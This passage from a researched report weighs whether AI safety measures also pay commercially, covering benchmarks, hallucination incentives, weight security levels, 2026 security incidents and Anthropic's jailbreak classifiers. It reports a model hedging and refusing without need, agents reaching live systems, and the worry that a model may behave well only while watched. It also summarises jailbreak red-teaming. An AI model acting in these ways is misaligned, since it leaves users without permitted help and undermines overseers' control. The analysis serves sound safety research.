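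Neither side had a controlled comparison, so the estimates are little more than informed guesses. The disagreement is still a problem for the windfall argument, because the more money a safety technique earns, the more it is likely to speed up AI. Christiano's defence works best if RLHF added little to profits, but in that case it was not much of a windfall. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as he argues, he is less responsible for any acceleration, but safety researchers can also take less credit for the benefits.

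A delay of weeks could still be worth accepting if the technique makes later safety work possible. Christiano argued that it does, since several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people use the same components. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But he rejected the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show which important failure each project would help prevent.

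### Safety scores that follow capability

To show that a profitable technique also makes AI safer, a developer needs a way to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or merely how capable a model is. The title is their term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues compared the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and a single number for each model, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means an identical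 order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Users' choice between two models (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
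| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one general-knowledge test, not with the full capabilities score. For comparison, American students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA scores are therefore about as closely correlated with general ability as scores on two exams in the same subject are with each other. Ren and colleagues found this kind of overlap with general ability in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

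The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they predict a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. The measure in the table removes that effect.

If more capable models are also more truthful, then progress in capability will solve some safety problems. Ren and colleagues accept this for particular properties and advise safety researchers to spend their time elsewhere. But this progress does not make AI safer overall. The bottom of the table shows that the more capable models also told users what they wanted to hear more often and contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Work on truthfulness that a developer would have done anyway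 adds little, and it does not address the weapons knowledge.

Another reply is that a correlation across different models does not show that a technique is useless. A researcher can apply the technique to one model and compare the results before and after. InstructGPT passes a version of this test. Contractors preferred it to a model of the same design with more than 100 times as many parameters, so size cannot explain the preference. Ren and colleagues do not dispute such comparisons, but they found that people often do not hold the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety result, although the test had a correlation of 76.8% with capability and its creators had included it only as a control.

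The correlations describe models from 2024 and may have changed as developers altered their training. Either way, a company that claims improved safety as a side benefit of its training should show an improvement over an equally capable model, on a test where greater capability alone would not improve the result.

### Why models guess

Leading models still often give confident false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, even though reliability looks like the easiest case for the co-benefit argument. Businesses lose money when a model outputs a made-up legal case or medical dose, so customers should favor developers whose models flag questions they can't answer reliably.

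Models give wrong answers partly because of their original training on text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained to predict text will make some errors even if every document it learns from is true. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai's team asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

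Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions and can each answer 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the cautious model says "I don't know" and the bold one guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the cautious model scores 60 and the bold one scores 64 on average, so the bold model ranks higher despite giving about 36 false answers.

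Taking points off for mistakes reverses the order. If each wrong answer costs one point, the cautious model still scores 60, but the bold one falls to 64 − 36 = 28. Kalai and colleagues propose a general rule, in which the test tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

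*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, and zero if it does not. The first number is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5 the penalty is one point, as in the example. With *t* at 0.9 it is nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They do not expect new hallucination tests to solve the problem while the main rankings still reward guessing. Searching the web can reduce errors, but when a search finds nothing useful, the scoring still favours a guess.

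The way customers choose models weakens the claim that the market will take care of reliability. A customer may want an honest model but often chooses by public rankings, where a developer that trains its model to be cautious may drop. The developer then gains less from making its model honest than that honesty is worth to customers. Better tests could correct this at little cost, which makes them a good candidate for a no-regrets measure.

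In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, launched one such test, AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and deducts points for wrong guesses. At launch, all but three of the models the firm had tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. This rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. A developer can evidently make large improvements quickly, but GPT-6 Astra still guessed wrongly on about half of these questions.

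A low rate does not necessarily make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by refusing to answer almost everything. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. The rate also excludes the questions that a model answers correctly. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives 15 wrong answers. One that answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest gives only eight, but most people would find it less useful.

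Still, a rate of 51% in a leading model suggests that guessing does not hurt sales very much. Customers may care more about other qualities, or they may find it hard to see the difference before they buy.

Reducing hallucinations is also less closely connected to catastrophic risk than it may seem. A model that reports its uncertainty is easier to supervise, which would help people who rely on AI for safety research or for running important systems. But a hallucination is a mistake, which is a different problem from knowingly concealing the truth, so a company could eliminate almost all hallucinations without learning whether its model would ever deceive it.

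### How well the training carries over

Much of the safety value of this training depends on what a model does in situations that its developer never tested. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although the training data contained very little of either. The model sometimes replied in English to a request in another language, and the researchers had picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so this was a promising observation more than a measurement.

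The researchers also found that some of what InstructGPT learned generalized badly. It hedged when it had no need to, and they suspected this was because contractors had been told to reward humility. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

Christiano described a more serious version of the problem. A model that learns to seek high ratings may behave well while people can check and correct it, then stop once it can overpower them. Until then, its ratings and sales would look excellent. He considered it an open question whether simple precautions would prevent this behavior.

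Customers would notice a failure that affected their everyday work, and the developer would lose business until it fixed the problem. Customers are much less likely to notice a failure that appears only when a model has an unusual opportunity to cause serious harm.

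## Protecting model weights from theft

Training a frontier model is expensive, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

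A theft also hurts people outside the company. The company's government may lose a technological lead over whichever country gets the model. The public loses the model's safeguards, because the thief can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk at an AI conference.

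Weight security therefore looks like the easiest safety measure to justify. A company that wants to protect its property and a government that wants to stay ahead of China both have good reason to pay for it, even if neither believes AI could cause a catastrophe. But security comes in degrees, and a company may want much less of it than the public needs.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, gave developers and governments a common scale. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. They then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

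| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
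| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

A company can buy most of what it needs for SL1. SL2 mainly requires applying known good practice everywhere. SL3 takes longer because the company must defend itself against its own staff, which means changing how they work with the model as well as which products it buys.

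SL4 depends partly on hardware. The experts strongly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. The technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and data-centre companies, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that companies must start years before they need SL5, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features to future designs.

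### Where the private benefit runs out

Protecting model weights from criminals and rival companies is a normal business expense. A criminal might demand a ransom, and a rival might use a stolen model to undercut the developer's prices. Thiergart gave the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Google would want to prevent such theft even if it had no concerns about AI catastrophe.

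According to RAND, SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of the experts thought that a company could secure its weights only by reducing the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and barely disruptive to normal work, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive.

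SL5 could restrict how a company trains its models. The task force's draft requires any system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to be inside a single secure facility. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between facilities on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart had warned in 2025 that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

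The company's benefit grows more slowly than the public's. A foreign intelligence agency might use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in another country's computer systems without taking any customers from the company that trained it. The company's reputation might not suffer either. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

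This can lead a company to spend too little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $500 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a state stealing the company's best model from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion, the extra security is worth 6% of that to the company, or $180 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the extra security is worth $1.38 billion a year to society, well above its cost.

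The same security can be worth buying for a more valuable company. In this example, it pays for itself once a theft would cost the company about $8.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic's value could exceed $1 trillion when it sold shares to the public, so a fall of less than 1% would be enough. The filing also warned investors that foreign states and the company's own staff might try to take its secrets. The warning is evidence that state theft matters to Anthropic commercially, but companies routinely list many risks in such filings, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic would pay to prevent such a theft.

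Developers may also benefit more from protecting their weights as AI does more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to earn an increasing share of a model's value by using it in their own labs. A stolen or sabotaged model would then cost them more, but they would have to start building the defences years before that value existed.

A company's spending on security also improves public safety less if its rivals do not spend. If five companies have similar models and one has poor security, a state can steal that company's model. The other four still protect their own property, but the public gets little of the benefit it would get if all five were secure.

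*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects for the paper. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance, and confidential computing fourth. They ranked a library of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for testing defences, and confidential computing did not make the top six. The most cost-effective projects are worth doing, but a government that chose only those would leave out some of the most important ones.

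Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security and could gain business from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Gekker and colleagues' argument for public money also fits the costs that RAND described two years earlier. Thiergart suggested other ways for governments to share the burden, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level.

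### What developers have promised

AI companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, while some were still much lower. She worked closely with the companies, but her estimate was informal and may now be out of date.

Anthropic has left the most detailed public record. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, called for stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. The policy's tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), differ from RAND's SLs. ASL-3 security was meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers.

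Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, before it had established whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls. Many of these, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, were already good practice at other careful organisations.

One control was more specific to AI. Because model weights take up so much storage, Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic's actual limits were preliminary, and it expected to tighten them. To set the limits, its staff had to learn how data normally left the company's systems, which also helped them detect and respond to other problems.

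Concern about catastrophe explains the timing of these controls better than profit does. Anthropic credits its policy with forcing it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and concern about chemical and biological weapons triggered the controls. A company with valuable secrets might have adopted most of them eventually.

About a week before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the standard, which until then had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic (2026), the revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders", along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor. A critic objected that a company should not relax a rule just before it has to comply, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exemption covered. The revised standard was weaker in this respect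 than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Dishonest employees are a commercial threat too, so the change suggests that even a measure with a large private benefit can be too expensive or inconvenient for a company.

Anthropic retreated further on protection against state attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company had also promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had achieved ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that stronger protections might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgement on SL5.

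Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. For a model that could automate AI research, the policy again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. Anthropic's own security commitments for such a model include better monitoring and "moonshot" research projects, launched by April 2026, into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.

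GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. The line between the measures Anthropic promises and those it only recommends is close to the point where the benefit to the company seems to end. Anthropic explains the change differently, saying that if it stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The two explanations are compatible, because a measure that benefited the company overall would not put it at a disadvantage.

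Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since called for a law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that advanced AI developers be required to have strong security standards for their weights, and says they should work with the government against major attackers. A company can have selfish reasons to support a rule it already meets, but this one would also make Anthropic's rivals pay for security too, which Anthropic says it needs before it can promise more.

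Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft. The task force aims to let a developer implement SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That would be valuable preparation, but no company is required to implement it.

### The security record in 2026

The first publicised failure of the year was unauthorised use of a model, not theft of its weights. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. A small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model raises AI security concerns* attributed this to poor controls at a supplier. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its own systems were breached.

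In August, Anthropic tightened its security after its AI agents reached real computer systems while the company was working on them. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported that the company cut back permanent access to the systems that hold model weights and blocked its computing clusters from sending data out by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of the company's own use of agents and a several-week pause in some higher-risk training.

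The immediate reason here was the models' behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against a misbehaving AI system overlap substantially with defences against a foreign state, because a barrier that keeps thieves out can also keep a model in. In this case, better protection against theft was a side benefit of trying to control AI. Anthropic also had ordinary business reasons to stop its agents from entering other people's systems, so the episode cannot be attributed to a single motive.

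In October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that an executive used. The case concerned company secrets more than model weights, and TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to its weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. In *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa mentioned the arrest as a sign of growing fears about espionage.

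In the other incident, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days and failed, then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the data they reached included meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

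The companies disagreed about how serious this was. Cathedral presented it as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic said the incident involved a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, containing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

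According to Inc. Russia, which summarised the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so it had a commercial interest in a dramatic result. But Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings, called them serious and thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic managed its software suppliers.

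If Anthropic's account is right, the barriers protecting the weights worked. The internal messages may still have been valuable, because some discussed its most advanced models. A later RAND report explains that research insights are much harder to contain than weights, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Researchers have to talk to one another, so a developer can't restrict insights to a few systems as it can with weights.

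Commercial interest is enough to explain why Anthropic closed the gap, since the company held other companies' contact details and was preparing to sell shares to the public. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reported that Anthropic informed federal officials and that Cathedral's report circulated within the government. One senior official was also worried that Chinese hackers might be able to gain the same access.

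At the end of November, Anthropic described further repairs and announced a delay in training its next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing third-party software with its own. The number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret because they can range from minor misconfigurations to serious weaknesses in the protection of the weights. Isolation is on RAND's list of measures for SL4, but a company has to meet the rest of the list too. RAND warned that heavy spending on one kind of defence does not make up for gaps in another.

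In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believes in the principles it wants Congress to put into law. That reason is public-spirited, but Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier and also had new investors to reassure. The motives probably differ from step to step. Any large software company would want to fix thousands of vulnerabilities, and the Cathedral intrusion gave Anthropic an obvious reason to rely less on outside software. Isolated clusters are harder to explain by profit alone, because they can slow researchers down and are most useful against the strongest attackers.

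Its rivals' behaviour would be better evidence than its own explanation. If OpenAI and Google also isolate their training clusters, though no law or agreement requires it, the commercial case for strong security is probably better than it looked in 2024.

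## Filters that block dangerous requests

Protecting model weights gets more expensive with each security level, but filters that stop a model from helping with weapons have become much cheaper. In January 2025 Anthropic's filter added almost a quarter to the computing cost of running a model. A year later the company had one that added about 1% and seemed to work at least as well. Modest commercial benefits might well cover the cost of the new filter, though they could hardly have covered the cost of the old one.

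### How a filter works

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. A misuse classifier is a second model that checks conversations for a few forbidden subjects, such as making chemical weapons. It estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions.

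*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its filter. Anthropic started with written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but not help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trained its classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, staff can change the rules and generate new examples. One classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

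The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers about many different steps and would not know enough to spot mistakes, so one leaked answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic began with a strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

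The filter with the 23.7% computing overhead was a later, more practical one that covered chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks, including kinds not used in training. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without a filter. With the filter, the refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

One filter therefore had the most impressive human testing, while another had the most acceptable drawbacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people paid through a bug bounty to break the system found one universal jailbreak.

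### From 24% to about 1%

Sharma and colleagues considered these drawbacks small enough for everyday use. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that they had limited the filter's use and described how the team had reduced them.

The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, which caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing power. They then added an initial classifier that needs less computing power. It checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the combined classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

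Finally, they cut the remaining computation to about an eighth by replacing the lightweight classifier with a probe. A model produces a long list of internal numbers as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total into a probability of harm, using the same formula that OpenAI's reward model applied to the difference between two scores.

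The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the internal numbers anyway. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

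The table shows what each filter would cost a service that spends $1 billion a year on running models. Cunningham and colleagues reported each filter's cost relative to the older design. The dollar figures are approximate because they assume that the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running models, as it did in 2025.

| Filter | Extra cost per year | Ordinary requests refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attacks |
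|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | $237 million | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | $356 million | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | $66 million | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | $8 million | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, or $10 million for this service. The service saves almost $230 million a year compared with the older design.

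The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, so the new design itself cut refusals by about a third. The rest of the drop must have come from something else, such as different thresholds or traffic.

A serious failure means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's failure rate, they would have expected to find three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new filter is probably at least as strong as the old one, but the evidence for the saving is much better than the evidence for greater protection.

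### Whether the filter pays for itself

Suppose, for illustration, that the filter's co-benefits are worth $30 million a year to the same service. The filter then fails the no-regrets test if it costs $237 million and passes if it costs $10 million, even if everyone's view of the risk of chemical weapons stays the same.

However, Anthropic did the early work when the filter was still expensive. Sharma and colleagues did it under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the safeguards Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included such filters. A strict no-regrets test might have rejected this technology, like solar panels, before it became cheap.

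The saving is large at Anthropic's scale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to running models for customers, a 23.7% overhead would cost about $1.06 billion, more than the company's $693 million operating loss for the period. A 1% overhead would cost about $45 million.

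The co-benefits are harder to estimate. A filter may spare the company a scandal. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes filters that also block distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business whether or not anyone is trying to build a weapon.

The most valuable benefit of filters may be permission to sell the model at all. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release only after Anthropic had explained and demonstrated its classifiers. This co-benefit is unusual because it depends on other people taking the catastrophic risk seriously. If officials and the public had thought the danger was imaginary, a company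 that agreed with them could have sold the model without a filter.

### Biologists and security staff

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests, some of which are presumably real attacks. The refusals are not spread evenly across subjects, so a service could lose more than 0.05% of its revenue. If 1% of requests were about biology and every refusal fell on that group, the system would refuse 5% of biologists' requests, and a laboratory might well cancel its subscription. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

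Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When they detect a forbidden subject, a weaker model answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests, because one session can contain many requests and these filters cover more subjects. Still, it suggests that filters disrupt users more as developers add subjects. Legitimate and dangerous requests are especially hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, because an employee checking a company's software for weaknesses may ask the same questions as an attacker.

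Anthropic accepted at launch that the filters would block some harmless requests, as Goldman (2026) reported, and said it was working on improvements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic sets the filters' scope and sensitivity, so it effectively decides how much risk its customers' research and security teams may take. Customers still need their own filters for anything else they want to block.

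Anthropic made matters worse by not always telling users when it applied safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after AI researchers objected, and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. Secrecy may make a filter harder to study, but it also means honest users can't tell whether an answer was restricted or simply bad.

Some people can legitimately avoid the problem. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to approved biology researchers and selected partners such as Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike. The exception is sensible, but someone has to check the applicants, and a small laboratory without approval still gets the filtered model.

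### Customers and data retention

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss misuse that someone spreads over many conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The company says it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

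The rule applied even when customers reached the model through another company's platform, and it overrode contracts under which Anthropic had agreed to keep no data. Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, where companies often have to control who can see their data. Anthropic responded by dropping the rule in September 2026. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention, so unhappy customers could switch to it.

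Anthropic's replacement lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Its automated systems still look for signs of serious misuse, but they send the warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic does not charge for the service, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

This keeps a co-benefit, because the monitoring can reveal that a thief is using a company's stolen login details, and the company has a strong reason to act on that warning. It has less reason to act if the warning is about a valued employee or would embarrass management.

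The service was due to reach customers in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention. Anthropic had just explained that effective detection requires stored data, so by its own account it was giving up some protection.

It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company's quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic discusses Fable's data-retention issues in its October prospectus. He lists them among the reasons for the weak quarter, along with unpopular versions of another Claude model, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the season. The retention dispute, which a safeguard caused,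 was therefore not necessarily the main reason for the slowdown.

### Who adopted filters, and why

OpenAI also had a two-stage filter in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe checks for attempted jailbreaks from the start.

Company policy seems to have mattered most at first. Both companies identified help with weapons as a particular concern in 2023, and Anthropic developed its filter to meet its own commitments. California's law on frontier AI cannot be the reason for the filters on Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic released that model four months before the law passed. By 2026 government pressure mattered too, at least for Fable 5.

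There is little sign that customers asked for the weapons filters. They did influence Anthropic's safeguards on data retention, but they wanted less intrusive ones. They were interested in monitoring mainly to protect their own systems. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, which suggests that it does not expect every safeguard to pay for itself.

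### Models that anyone can download

A developer can require a filter only while the model runs on computers the developer controls or supervises. Anyone who downloads the weights, like a thief who steals them, can run the model without the filter and, as Leicht points out, train out its refusals.

Open models are widely used. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, they processed more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Most of that traffic is presumably harmless. But the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so the filters on a new closed model may help for only a few months before someone can download a model with similar abilities.

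## Government AI safety work presented as national security

A developer's filters stop protecting people once anyone can download a similar model without them. Governments can test every company's models and restrict who uses them, but politicians need a reason to act. In 2023 Britain and the US set up AI safety institutes to study the most serious risks. By 2025 the word "safety" had become unpopular in politics, and both countries removed it from their institutes' names and presented the work as national security.

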